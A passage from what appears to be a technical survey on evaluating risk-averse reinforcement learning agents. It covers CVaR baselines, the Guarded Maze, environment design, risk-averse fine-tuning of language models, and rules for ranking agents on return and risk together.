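| PointGoal1 | ORAC, trained at 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, trained at 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, trained at 0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
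| PointButton1 | ORAC, trained at 0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

In both studies, SAC-Lagrangian exceeds its mean budget, and its tail is several times the budget. Their results differ on what tail constraints can achieve. On PointGoal1, ORAC cut the CVaR at 0.25 by two-thirds and lost only 7% of the return. WCSAC did almost as well, with a return of 32.1 and a CVaR of 10.6, so the result doesn't depend on ORAC's exploration.

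The milder risk level explains only part of the disagreement. If the worst quarter of episodes has an average cost of 10.0, the worst tenth can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. That might well fail Tetteh and Fleming's test at α = 0.1, but it is far below the 5 times or more that they found under tighter constraints, and return did not collapse.

The budget wasn't larger per step either, since 10 in 400 steps is the same rate as 25 in 1,000. Training time is a more likely explanation. Tetteh and Fleming trained for 1 million steps, a fifth as long as McCarthy and colleagues and a tenth as long as Chemingui and colleagues. Tetteh and Fleming's CPO agents had a return of only 2.9 on PointGoal1, while CPO in the SteinGate study averaged 19.2 in its safe episodes alone.

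How a method calculates CVaR during training also matters. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC's original approach, which averages the highest predicted quantiles, left CVaR at level 0.5 above the budget on both tasks. On PointGoal1, this CVaR was 14.3, compared with 9.0 for a version based on a formula like Rockafellar and Uryasev's. Tetteh and Fleming's quantile critic resembles the original approach. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the original version kept a return of 34.9.

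McCarthy and colleagues were not always able to maintain return in their experiments. In a simulation of a building with random power cuts, ORAC lowered the CVaR at 0.05 from 861 to 703, within a budget of 720, but return fell from −606 to −1,299.

They also built a small maze that shows how a tail constraint can fail even when a good safe policy exists. The cost budget is 5. A long route always costs 4, while a short one costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes. The short route's mean cost is 4.7, so it meets the mean limit, and SAC-Lagrangian took it in all ten training runs. WCSAC, trained at α = 0.05, found the long route in six runs, but it could get stuck and take neither route. ORAC found the long route in all ten. The stuck agents had low returns because they explored poorly, and Tetteh and Fleming's navigation agents may have had a similar problem. Training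 them for 5 million steps would be a simple check.

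## Baselines and test environments that can reveal risk aversion

An agent trained on CVaR can achieve a higher CVaR than one trained on the mean even when neither is risk-averse. Researchers typically conclude from this result that the risk objective works, which may be true, but the result alone doesn't show it.

### What the usual comparison assumes

Getting from "higher CVaR" to "the risk objective works" takes five premises:

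1. The difference in CVaR is larger than its sampling error.
2. The risk-neutral agent is close to the best that risk-neutral training can achieve.
3. The two agents differ in their objective and in nothing else that matters, such as the optimiser, the amount of data or the effort spent on tuning.
4. The environment offers a real choice between a better mean and a better tail.
5. The risk-averse agent still does the task.

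Suppose a team trains a risk-neutral delivery robot badly. It takes the same shortcut past the stairs as robot A but falls on 8% of trips instead of 4%, so its mean return is 12 and its CVaR at 0.1 is −60. The team then trains a second robot with a new CVaR method that happens to use a better optimiser, and this robot behaves exactly like A, with a mean of 16 and a CVaR of −20. CVaR has risen by 40 points, but the second robot still takes the dangerous route. The whole gain comes from falling less often, and a good risk-neutral method would have produced the same robot.

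More data, more tuning or a head start could produce the same result. The team can control for most of these explanations by using its own method with α set to 1 as the baseline, because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean. Both agents then have the same optimiser, network, inputs and number of training steps, and the team can give both the same number of tuning attempts. A well-known risk-neutral algorithm is still worth including, in case the new method optimises the mean poorly.

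### When the risk-averse agent wins on both numbers

The mean returns in the robot example already show the problem. A fully optimised risk-neutral agent has the highest mean return that any policy can reach. If the risk-averse agent has both a higher CVaR and a higher mean, the risk-neutral baseline was not optimal, and some or all of the CVaR gain may come from better training.

There are a few exceptions. The difference in means may be noise, the baseline may have maximised discounted return while the test measured undiscounted return, or the risk-averse agent may have had a larger network or an extra input. A tie in the means is also not a problem, as with robot D, which matches robot A's mean and has a much better tail.

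A baseline can pass this check and still be poor. Suppose the badly trained robot falls on 6% of trips, for a mean of 14 and a CVaR of −40. Robot B, which takes the long way and always earns 12, has a CVaR 52 points higher and a mean 2 points lower. Compared with a properly trained A, B's CVaR is only 32 points higher and its mean is 4 points lower. The weak baseline therefore exaggerates how much risk aversion improves CVaR and understates how much it reduces the mean.

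No agent should have a higher CVaR than one that fully optimises CVaR, so a "risk-averse" agent with a lower CVaR than a risk-neutral one has not fully optimised its objective.

A method that does better on both return and tail risk may still be worth using, because practice on difficult episodes could be good training in itself. But its designers should then describe it as a better way to train, not as evidence of the benefits of risk aversion.

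### The Guarded Maze

Much of this literature uses a test from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). An agent starts at a random point in one corner of a small maze and has to reach a goal worth 16 points. It loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard demands a toll with probability 0.2. The toll follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32, and the agent can't tell in advance whether the guard is there. A longer route avoids the zone.

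The average toll per crossing is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. The detour's extra steps subtract more than that from the return, so the short route has the better mean, but its tail is very bad. The toll exceeds 44 points in 5% of episodes, since 0.2 × exp(−44.4/32) = 0.05, and those tolls average about 76 points.

Greenberg and colleagues compared six agents at α = 0.05:

| Agent | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
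|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, risk-neutral | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, a risk-neutral distributional method | 3 | −73 |
| GCVaR, the standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, using CVaR only to pick actions | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, using CVaR in training as well | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, their own method | 2 | −7 |

GCVaR never reaches the goal. In every episode, it wanders around the safe part of the maze until it has lost the maximum of 32 points. Its CVaR is still 31 points better than that of the risk-neutral policy gradient, so someone comparing CVaR alone would usually conclude that it had succeeded. All three unsuccessful CVaR agents beat both risk-neutral agents on CVaR in this way.

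CeSoR gives up 2 points of mean return to gain 56 points of CVaR, which is a real trade-off between return and tail risk. The two risk-neutral agents differ by 1 point in mean return and 10 points in CVaR, so a CVaR gap of about 10 points in this maze is weak evidence of risk aversion.

### Blindness to success

GCVaR fails because it learns only from its worst episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call the problem "blindness to success", and their training records show how it develops:

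1. At first, about 70% of episodes reach the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one.
2. The worst 5% of each batch include the episodes with large tolls, so the agent learns to avoid the short route.
3. By about the 15th batch, up to half of the episodes take the long route. These are good episodes, so none of them is ever in the worst 5%, and the agent never learns from them.
4. By then, in most batches, the worst 5% consist entirely of episodes that wandered and returned exactly −32. With no episode below the quantile, learning all but stops.

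The researchers also prove that this is hard to escape by luck. Suppose the worst β fraction of a policy's returns are all identical, with β greater than α. With N episodes per batch, the chance that the agent breaks out within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the chance of escape is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because the worst α fraction is then more likely to contain only identical failures. Starting from a trained risk-neutral agent doesn't help either, since that agent already prefers the short route.

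CeSoR starts training with α = 1 and gradually lowers it to 0.05 over the first 80% of training, so the agent sees successful episodes early on. It also makes guards more common and tolls higher in the training mazes, and corrects for this with importance weights. Neither change is enough alone. With only the gradual schedule, the agent settles on the short route, and with only the harder mazes, it overlooks successful episodes, as GCVaR does.

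CeSoR therefore controlled the guard during training, which the other agents could not do. This difference matters more for a claim that CeSoR is the better algorithm than for the comparison with the risk-neutral agent. The risk-neutral agent had already found the route with the best mean return, so meeting more guards would not have improved its performance on its own objective.

The results were similar in two other tasks, both at α = 0.01. In a driving game, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines', and GCVaR did worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral agent, so it fails the reverse check. In the other task, an agent rents servers to handle user requests, and demand peaks suddenly about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, but its average cost was 7% higher. It normally ran five servers and added more when needed. The risk-neutral agent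 ran four, and GCVaR ran eight at all times.

Greenberg and colleagues chose each agent's final policy by its own objective on separate validation episodes, using mean return for the risk-neutral agent and CVaR for the others. This is the right approach, because choosing every policy by CVaR would misrepresent the risk-neutral agent. Their confidence intervals, however, cover only variation between episodes, not between training runs.

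### Later methods and what their baselines lacked

Three later methods address blindness to success without needing to control the environment's hazards. Each comparison shows how easily methods can differ in more than their objective.

**Mixture policies.** In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe that a cautious agent often needs caution in only a few places. Their agent therefore blends a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, and learns how much weight to give each in each state. In a version of the Guarded Maze, it learned the safe route while the standard CVaR policy gradient learned nothing useful, over ten training runs each. But the researchers had calculated the best risk-neutral policy beforehand and built it into their agent, while the baseline started from scratch. The result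 shows that starting with this policy prevents blindness to success, but not how the two methods would compare if both had to find the goal themselves.

In the other tasks, the mixture agent had to learn its risk-neutral part during training. In the spacecraft-landing task with noisy rewards on the right, its return was close to the risk-neutral agent's, and it landed more often on the left. In a pole-balancing task, the standard CVaR method also learned to avoid the noisy region, so whether blindness to success occurs depends on the environment as well as the method.

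*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but counts returns above a cap as equal to the cap, so the agent maximises E[min(R, cap)]. The paper proves that if the cap is the α-quantile of the policy with the best CVaR, the policy this method finds also has the best CVaR. For robots A, B and C at α = 0.1, the right cap is 12, which is B's quantile. A then scores 0.96 × 12 − 0.04 × 80 = 8.3 and B scores 12, so the method picks B. With a cap of 20, A scores 16 and the method picks A. Any cap above about 15.8 gives this wrong answer.

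Since nobody knows the right cap in advance, the method estimates it during training and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum.

The standard CVaR policy gradient lacks features that most modern methods have, such as a learned estimate of each state's value, so beating it might only show that those features help. Mead and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline, CVaR-PPO, which applies the popular PPO algorithm to the worst α fraction of episodes. They also gave every method the same total number of environment steps. With that total fixed, a method that discards 95% of its episodes must either learn from smaller batches or update less often, and they used whichever worked better for each baseline.

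These are the outcomes of six training runs per method in the Guarded Maze, at α = 0.05:

| Method | Safe route | Short route | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The result against CVaR-PPO, the stronger baseline, is six to two. Without that baseline, it would have been six to zero. By an exact test, a difference at least as large as six to two would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In a simpler grid maze, CVaR-PPO also found the safe route consistently, but needed about twice as many steps.

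In a driving task, two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination. The researchers left these two out of their main plot to give a more representative baseline, and included them in an appendix. CVaR-PPO performs about as well as Return Capping without these runs, but its average is much worse when they are included. Leaving them out favored CVaR-PPO, but a study of bad outcomes should show in its main result that a method failed in a quarter of its training runs.

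On the landing task, Return Capping needed a minimum cap based on the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral agent. Training that agent took 400,000 steps, and Mead and colleagues added a second curve that includes these steps. Any method that relies on a pretrained agent should also count the data used to train that agent.

**Quantile gradients.** Luo and Delage compared their method, which adds a quantile term that uses every episode, with four other CVaR methods and a risk-neutral one. They ran each method ten times and chose every learning rate from the same set of values. On the landing task, their method and Return Capping both reached high returns quickly, but only theirs landed on the left nearly every time. It also had the highest CVaR at level 0.2. On the pole-balancing task, Return Capping again had high returns but did not reliably avoid the noisy region. The standard CVaR policy gradient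 did avoid it but learned slowly.

In Luo and Delage's maze, Return Capping sometimes settled on the short route, although it had found the safe one in all six of Mead and colleagues' runs. The cap may explain part of this difference. Luo and Delage set it to the theoretically correct value, which they could calculate for their maze. In Mead and colleagues' mazes, the theoretically correct value had worked worst, because a high cap draws the agent to the short route before it has discovered the long one. A much lower minimum cap had worked best. The two studies also used different mazes, batch sizes and update rules.

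### Environments in which the two objectives disagree

Many standard benchmarks can't reveal risk aversion, even with a good baseline. In the usual locomotion tasks, a simulated body earns reward for moving forward. The physics is deterministic, so most bad episodes come from stumbling, and stumbling less improves both the mean return and the tail. Training on CVaR should therefore produce much the same gait as training on the mean, and an agent with a better CVaR has probably just learned to run better.

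To reveal risk aversion, researchers add a hazard to the test environment. In the mixture-policy study, Luo and colleagues took HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated animals, and added noise with a standard deviation of 50 to the reward whenever the animal was more than 3 units behind its starting point. They also rewarded distance from the start in either direction, so that neither direction was better on average. A risk-averse agent should therefore run forwards. They left out bodies that move more easily in one direction, since agents with those bodies might run forwards for reasons unrelated to risk.

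Two years later, Luo and Delage dropped HalfCheetah and Ant as well, because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the start, where it is unclear what risk-averse behaviour would mean. They write that designing environments with well-defined and practically relevant risk-averse objectives "is itself a nontrivial research problem".

Mead and colleagues point out another weakness in such designs. If the added noise has a mean of zero, a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the noisy side. In the landing task, always landing on the left is then optimal for both the mean and CVaR, so a high rate of left landings doesn't prove risk aversion. They fixed this by adding 70 points to every landing on the right, on top of noise with a standard deviation of 100. A risk-neutral agent should now land on the right, but a risk-averse agent at α = 0.2 should still land on the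 left, because the worst fifth of these bonuses average about 70 − 140 = −70.

They also removed the Guarded Maze's 32-point limit on step penalties. With the limit, standing still has a better CVaR than the short route, at −32 against about −63. Without it, an agent that never reaches the goal loses about 160 points, so the short route becomes the more attractive mistake. Their grid maze has a longer detour than the one it was based on, with routes of 6 and 14 steps instead of 9 and 11. An agent can easily find a detour by accident if it is short, so a short one tests the method less.

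Calculating the best policy for each objective before training can show whether an environment is suitable. In the betting game that Mead and colleagues used, the player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake. Betting everything each time has the highest mean gain, about 252 tokens, but it loses everything 74% of the time, so its CVaR at 0.2 is −16. Betting nothing scores 0 on both measures and careful betting scores above 0 on both, so the three strategies are easy to tell apart.

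The driving task is a less clear test of risk aversion. A stretch of highway has a cost of 1, 2 or 18 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 6.4. A stretch of main road has a cost of 2, 4 or 13 with the same probabilities, for an average of 5.9. The highway has both a higher average and a higher maximum cost per stretch, so a risk-neutral driver should choose it only where the highway route has fewer stretches.

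An environment with a known safe behaviour also lets the evaluator check for that behaviour in fewer test episodes than an accurate estimate of CVaR requires. In the Guarded Maze, the CVaR at 0.05 of the short route has a standard error of about 20 points with 100 episodes. The agent's route is visible in nearly every episode, so the evaluator can identify it from far fewer than 100.

### Scoring every agent at every risk level

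Training agents at several risk levels and scoring each one at all of those levels gives much more evidence than comparing two agents at a single level. In an invented example, an agent trained at α = 0.5 takes a shortcut slowly. Its return is 17 on 98% of trips and −83 on the rest.

| Trained at | Mean (α = 1) | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (robot A) | 16 | 12 | −20 |
| α = 0.5 (slow shortcut) | 15 | 13 | −3 |
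| α = 0.1 (robot B) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each agent has the best score in the column it was trained for. Better optimisation alone would not produce this pattern, because a better-trained agent would tend to score best in every column. If the agent trained at α = 0.1 had the best score in every column, the other two would be under-trained. If all the rows were nearly identical, either the risk setting would have no effect or the environment would offer no trade-off.

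The same design works for other risk parameters. For the share-trading agents of Jonnalagadda and colleagues, computing entropic values at every β would show whether the drawdowns were uneven because the agents failed to meet the objective or because drawdown measures something other than the objective.

Cost-constrained agents should show a different pattern, in which a stricter constraint lowers the cost tail at every level and usually reduces return somewhat. McCarthy and colleagues' robots showed this pattern on PointGoal1.

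### Counting catastrophes and changing the conditions

A count of disasters is a useful second measure because, unlike CVaR, it does not depend on how many points the designer deducts for a disaster. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for planning agents, which choose each action by simulating many possible futures. These agents store the whole distribution of results for each action and choose by CVaR, whereas ordinary planners of this kind store only the average.

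Trinh and colleagues tested their new planners on five tasks in which the action with the best mean differs from the one with the best CVaR, including the betting game and the Guarded Maze. With the same search depth and number of simulations as ordinary planners, the new planners generally had better CVaR and fewer catastrophes, such as bankruptcy or falling off a cliff. The ordinary planners remained competitive on the mean. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from information about the tail and not from better exploration.

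The evidence points that way, since the new planners did not do better on both measures. But they also explore differently from the ordinary planners, choosing actions partly by random draws from their uncertainty estimates. Running them at α = 1, where they optimize the mean, would isolate the effect of the risk objective.

Like CVaR, a count of catastrophes needs the mean return beside it, since GCVaR would have a perfect count in the Guarded Maze.

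Agents can also be tested under changed conditions, such as a different guard frequency. Based on the means that Greenberg and colleagues report, the short route is worth about 10.4 points before tolls and the long route about 2. If the guard is present with probability p, the short route's mean is 10.4 − 32p, which is 4 at p = 0.2 and −2.4 at p = 0.4. Above about p = 0.26, the long route is better on average too. An evaluator who isn't sure how common guards are might well choose the cautious agent even without caring about the tail.

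This test favours an agent that trained with more guards, as CeSoR did, so the evaluator should also try changes that no agent saw in training. A harsh one would be to move the guard to the long route. The agents observe only their own location, so the cautious agent has learned to avoid one place rather than guards in general, and it would walk into the guard.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

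The same questions arise when fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning. An episode is one response to one prompt, and the return is the score a reward model gives it. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the CVaR of this score, using a gradual schedule like CeSoR's. They compared these models with ordinarily fine-tuned ones on tasks about sentiment and toxic text, and they report that the risk-averse models avoided toxic outputs better and remained effective at generating text.

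Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless and 10% are provocative, and a reward model scores responses from 0 to 100.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Provocative prompts | Average | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90 | 20 | 83 | 20 |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | 86 | 50 | 82.4 | 50 |
| Refuses every request | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The risk-averse model gains 30 points in the tail and loses only 0.6 on average, which looks like an excellent tradeoff. The model that refuses everything does even better in the tail, but it is useless.

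The tail here consists entirely of provocative prompts, so risk-averse training amounts to training more on them. Ordinary fine-tuning on data with more provocative prompts might achieve the same result, so it is a natural baseline to add alongside the risk-averse method at α = 1. If it matches the risk-averse model on both return and tail risk, the developers could have changed only the data and kept the ordinary objective.

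## Ranking agents on return and risk together

A test that measures both return and risk gives two numbers for each agent, and the agent with the better return may have the worse risk score. Robot A, which takes the shortcut past the stairs, has a mean return of 16 and a CVaR at 0.1 of −20. Robot B, which takes the long way, scores 12 on both. Any rule for choosing between them includes a judgement about how much average return a better tail is worth. The table shows which of robots A, B and C ranks first under some common rules. Robot C stays on its charger and scores 0 on both measures.

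| Rule | Setting | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | None | A and B |
| Weighted sum | Weight on CVaR below 1/9 | A |
| Weighted sum | Weight on CVaR above 1/9 | B |
| Best mean within a risk limit | CVaR of at least −25 | A |
| Best mean within a risk limit | CVaR of at least 0 | B |
| Best CVaR at a required mean | Mean of at least 15 | A |
| Best CVaR at a required mean | Mean of at least 10 | B |
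| Sharpe ratio | Benchmark of 0 | B |
| Safety gate on each trip | A fall scores zero | A |
| Safety gate on the whole agent | Any fall disqualifies | B |

### Pareto efficiency

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both mean return and CVaR and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy in the comparison dominates it, and the efficient policies form the Pareto frontier. B dominates C, while neither A nor B dominates the other. Adding a policy D with a mean of 16 and a CVaR of 12 would change the frontier, because D dominates all three.

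This rule assumes only that the user wants more of both numbers, so it often leaves several candidates. It also sets no minimum standard, so the policy with the highest mean is efficient however bad its tail is, unless another policy has the same mean and a better tail.

### Weighted sums and limits

A weighted sum scores each policy as (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR, where w is the weight on CVaR. Robot A scores 16 − 36w and robot B scores 12 at any w, so they tie at w = 1/9. At that weight, one point of mean return is worth eight points of CVaR, so A's 4-point lead in mean return offsets B's 32-point lead in CVaR. Using a weighted sum means assuming that this exchange rate never changes, so raising CVaR from −20 to −10 is worth as much as raising it from 0 to 10.

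A weighted sum can also overlook efficient policies. Suppose another robot returns 15 on 90% of its trips and −5 on the rest, for a mean of 13 and a CVaR of −5. Neither A nor B dominates it, but one of them always has a higher weighted score. Someone who wanted the best mean with a CVaR of at least −10 would choose this robot over both. (Sending A on a random quarter of trips and B on the others would be better still, with a mean of 13 and a CVaR of 2.8.)

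One rule is to set a limit on risk and then maximise return. As Su and colleagues put it, cost determines which policies are feasible, and reward ranks those policies. This rule suits a legal or physical limit. An agent gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, and it is equally unacceptable whether it exceeds the limit by a little or a lot. The reverse rule, which minimises risk at a required return, suits an operator who has promised a certain level of service and gains nothing from exceeding it.

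### Hypervolume

Many methods can produce a range of policies, from bold to cautious, so comparing them requires a score for each method's whole frontier. The usual score is hypervolume, which is an area when there are two measures. The evaluator picks a reference point worse than every policy, draws a rectangle from that point to each policy, and measures the total area the rectangles cover.

With a reference point at a mean of 0 and a CVaR of −100, A's rectangle has an area of 16 × 80 = 1,280 and B's has an area of 12 × 112 = 1,344. Together they cover 1,664. If the evaluator moves the reference CVaR to −200, A's area is 2,880 and B's is 2,544, so their order reverses. The order switches at a reference CVaR of −116, which is unrelated to either robot's quality. *APEX* (2026), which trains image-and-text models on several goals at once, points out that if each model contributes only one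 point, hypervolume measures the overall size of the improvement and not the range of available trade-offs.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) objects that hypervolume values don't correspond to any real-world notion of value. It also argues that the measure doesn't apply to users with a fixed exchange rate, because policies they would never choose can increase the hypervolume. For example, the robot with a mean of 13 and a CVaR of −5 adds 15 to the area covered by A and B, although no weighted sum of mean and CVaR ranks it first.

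The expected utility metric does not need a reference point. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average weighted score over a range of possible weights, using the policy meant for each weight. If every weight on CVaR from 0 to 1 is equally likely, B alone scores 12, and A and B together score 12.2. Adding A improves this metric by less than 2%, but it increases the hypervolume by 24% with the first reference point. The gain in expected utility is small because A scores higher than B only when the weight on CVaR is below 1/9. If all the weights were in that range, adding A would raise the expected utility from 12 to 14.

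### Sharpe and Sortino ratios

The Sharpe ratio, from finance, is the mean return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation. The Sortino ratio instead divides by the downside deviation, the square root of the average squared shortfall below a target. With the benchmark and target both at 0, A has a Sharpe ratio of 0.82 and a Sortino ratio of 1. D has the same Sharpe ratio as A, but its Sortino ratio is infinite because its return never falls below the target. B's ratios are both infinite, and C's are both undefined because they are 0 divided by 0.

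Ratios make sense for investors because an investor can hold half of a portfolio in cash, which halves both the return above the benchmark and the risk, so only the ratio between them matters. A robot's operator usually can't scale a policy this way. A robot that always earned 1 point would have the same infinite ratio as B but be much less useful.

The Sharpe ratio also rewards higher risk when the mean return is negative, which is common in tasks where the reward counts only expenses. An agent with a mean return of −10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a Sharpe ratio of −2. If its standard deviation rises to 20 and its mean stays the same, the ratio improves to −0.5.

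### Stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance compares whole distributions of returns and gives a verdict only when a large class of users would agree with it. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use two versions:

- **First-order dominance** requires a policy's quantile to be at least as high as the other policy's at every level. Anyone who prefers higher returns to lower ones can then accept it as the better choice.
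- **Second-order dominance** requires the CVaR to be at least as high at every level, including α = 1 (the mean). Anyone who is also risk-averse can then accept the policy as the better choice.

D dominates B in both senses, since D returns 12 or 112 and B always returns 12. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher mean and B has the higher CVaR at every α below 0.5.

D doesn't dominate A in either sense, even though it has the same mean and its CVaR at 0.1 is 32 points higher. Between α = 0.5 and α = 1, A has the higher CVaR; at α = 0.8, it is 15 for A and 12 for D. A risk-averse customer could reasonably prefer A if returns above 20 were of no use to them. With returns capped at 20, A averages 16 and D averages 12.3. The Pareto comparison doesn't show this because it uses only two points on the CVaR curve.

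Dominance can also be used to check scoring rules. Nitsure and colleagues list several that never contradict second-order dominance, including the mean minus the Gini deviation, which scores D at 12.16 and B at 12. Like variance penalties, the mean minus the standard deviation fails this check, because it scores D at only −3.6, below B.

### Dominance tests on language models

Strict dominance is rare in real data, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how close each model comes to it. They compute a violation ratio by squaring the gaps between two models' curves and taking the fraction of the total that comes from places where dominance fails. They average each model's ratios against all the other models, rank the models by this average, and use a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to chance.

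They applied this to the outputs of 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, scoring each output with eight automatic quality metrics. To combine the metrics, they converted each score to its percentile among all the models' outputs and took the geometric mean of the percentiles. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which leaderboards often use. A win rate measures how often a model's output is better, but not by how much. Robot A would also beat B by win rate, since it earns more on 96% of trips.

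In a second test, on toxic text, the first-order and second-order rankings of five open models were mostly the same. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the larger models produced more toxic text. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to compare several metrics jointly, accounting for how they depend on each other.

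These rankings still contain hidden value judgements. The percentiles ignore severity, because an output a thousand times worse than the next-worst one is only one place lower. The violation ratio also gives more weight to some parts of the distribution. The first-order ratio is 0.85 for robot A and 0.15 for robot B, so B ranks higher. The second-order ratio is supposed to be more risk-averse, but it is 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so A ranks higher even though it is the robot that falls down the stairs. The order reverses because the second-order ratio uses α × CVaR, which shrinks differences in the tail. B's 32-point advantage at α = 0.1 counts as 3.2, less than A's 4-point advantage in the mean.

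### How the scale can decide the ranking

Return and cost usually have different units, so evaluators often rescale each so that the lowest value in the comparison becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An agent's rescaled values then depend on which other agents are in the comparison.

With only A, B and C, A has a rescaled mean of 1 and a rescaled CVaR of 0, while B has a rescaled mean of 0.75 and a rescaled CVaR of 1. With equal weights, B scores 0.875 and A scores 0.5, so B ranks higher. Adding a reckless robot that returns 20 on 90% of trips and −980 on the rest, with a mean of −80 and a CVaR of −980, makes the CVaR scale 31 times as long and the mean scale 6 times as long. A now scores 0.984 and B scores 0.979, so A ranks higher, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose the new robot. In the original units, the weight on CVaR has dropped from 1/3 to about 0.09, which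 is below the 1/9 at which A overtakes B.

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, ran into this problem in a benchmark of industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power plants and managing stock. They tested eight cost-constrained algorithms for ten episodes per task and compared them in three steps:

1. Find the Pareto-efficient algorithms on average reward and average cost.
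2. Rescale both numbers to run from 0 to 1 within each task, and calculate (1 − w) × reward − w × cost for 101 evenly spaced values of w between 0 and 1.
3. Name as best the algorithm that wins at the most values of w.

In one task, the agent runs three compressors, schedules their maintenance and buys extra product when needed. The cost budget is 25. The table lists the efficient algorithms and the number of weights at which each wins. The last two columns are recalculated from the published averages, with reward rescaled over all eight algorithms in both.

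| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Wins, cost rescaled from 0 to 1 | Wins, cost divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 36 | 100 |
| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 25 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID (identical results) | −274 | 11,461 | 40 | 1 |

SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID tie for first under the benchmark's rule, with a cost 458 times the budget. Their reward is probably high because they make too little product. The reward counts only the expense of production and purchases, while unmet demand counts as a cost, so underproducing raises the reward. If the evaluator divides cost by the budget instead, TRPO-Lagrangian wins at every weight except the one that ignores cost.

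Ramanujam and colleagues warn that normalisation can shrink large differences in violations and so favour high-reward methods over a wider range of weights. Fixing the scale in advance would stop it from depending on which agents are compared. The budget is a natural unit for cost. The benchmark offers an unusually good reference for reward in its deterministic tasks, where an optimisation solver can calculate the best possible reward.

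Under a hard limit, TRPO-Lagrangian would also be the choice in the compressor task, but OnCRPO, another algorithm, would fail because its cost of 25.56 exceeds the budget of 25. The two have almost the same reward. Reporting the size of each violation alongside the pass or fail result would show readers how close such cases are.

The best algorithm in a comparison may still be unacceptable. TRPO-Lagrangian was best in three of the eight main tasks, more than any other algorithm, but in two of those three its cost was 71, nearly three times the budget. No algorithm met the budget in either task. Whether an algorithm is efficient also depends on which others it is compared with. In the stock-management task, OnCRPO was the only efficient algorithm, with a reward of 7,599 and no cost. A classical rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low earned 10,949. If that rule also avoids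 violations, OnCRPO is no longer efficient once the rule is included.

### Safety gates

A multiplicative safety gate multiplies the score for the task by a safety score, so that good work can't compensate for a serious violation. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use one to test language-model agents on 300 tasks, such as handling email and editing files. Each attempt scores

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness),

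where robustness measures how well the agent recovers from deliberately injected errors, such as a failed request to a server. Of the 300 tasks, 86 include rules against particular actions, such as emailing someone the task never authorised. Breaking any of these rules sets safety, and therefore the whole score, to zero. Ye and colleagues treat minor and severe violations alike on purpose, arguing that an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action is not partially deployable.

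However, the gate applies to each attempt, so averaging over attempts still lets high returns offset falls. Suppose a delivery robot scores its return divided by 20 on each trip, or zero if it falls. A averages 0.96 and B averages 0.6, so A ranks higher. Making each fall a hundred times worse wouldn't change this, because a fall would still score zero. If a single fall should disqualify a robot, the gate has to apply to the whole test, and the result then depends on the number of trips. A has a 13% chance of completing 50 trips without a fall.

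Ye and colleagues also checked whether their weights of 0.8 on completion and 0.2 on robustness affected the ranking of 14 models on 161 general tasks. They varied the completion weight from 0.5 to 1, gave the rest to robustness, and compared each new ranking with the original by Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. For average scores, the correlation was at least 0.93, so at most about 3 of the 91 pairs switched. For Pass^3, the share of tasks on which a model passes all three attempts, the correlation fell as low as 0.78, which means about 10 pairs switched.

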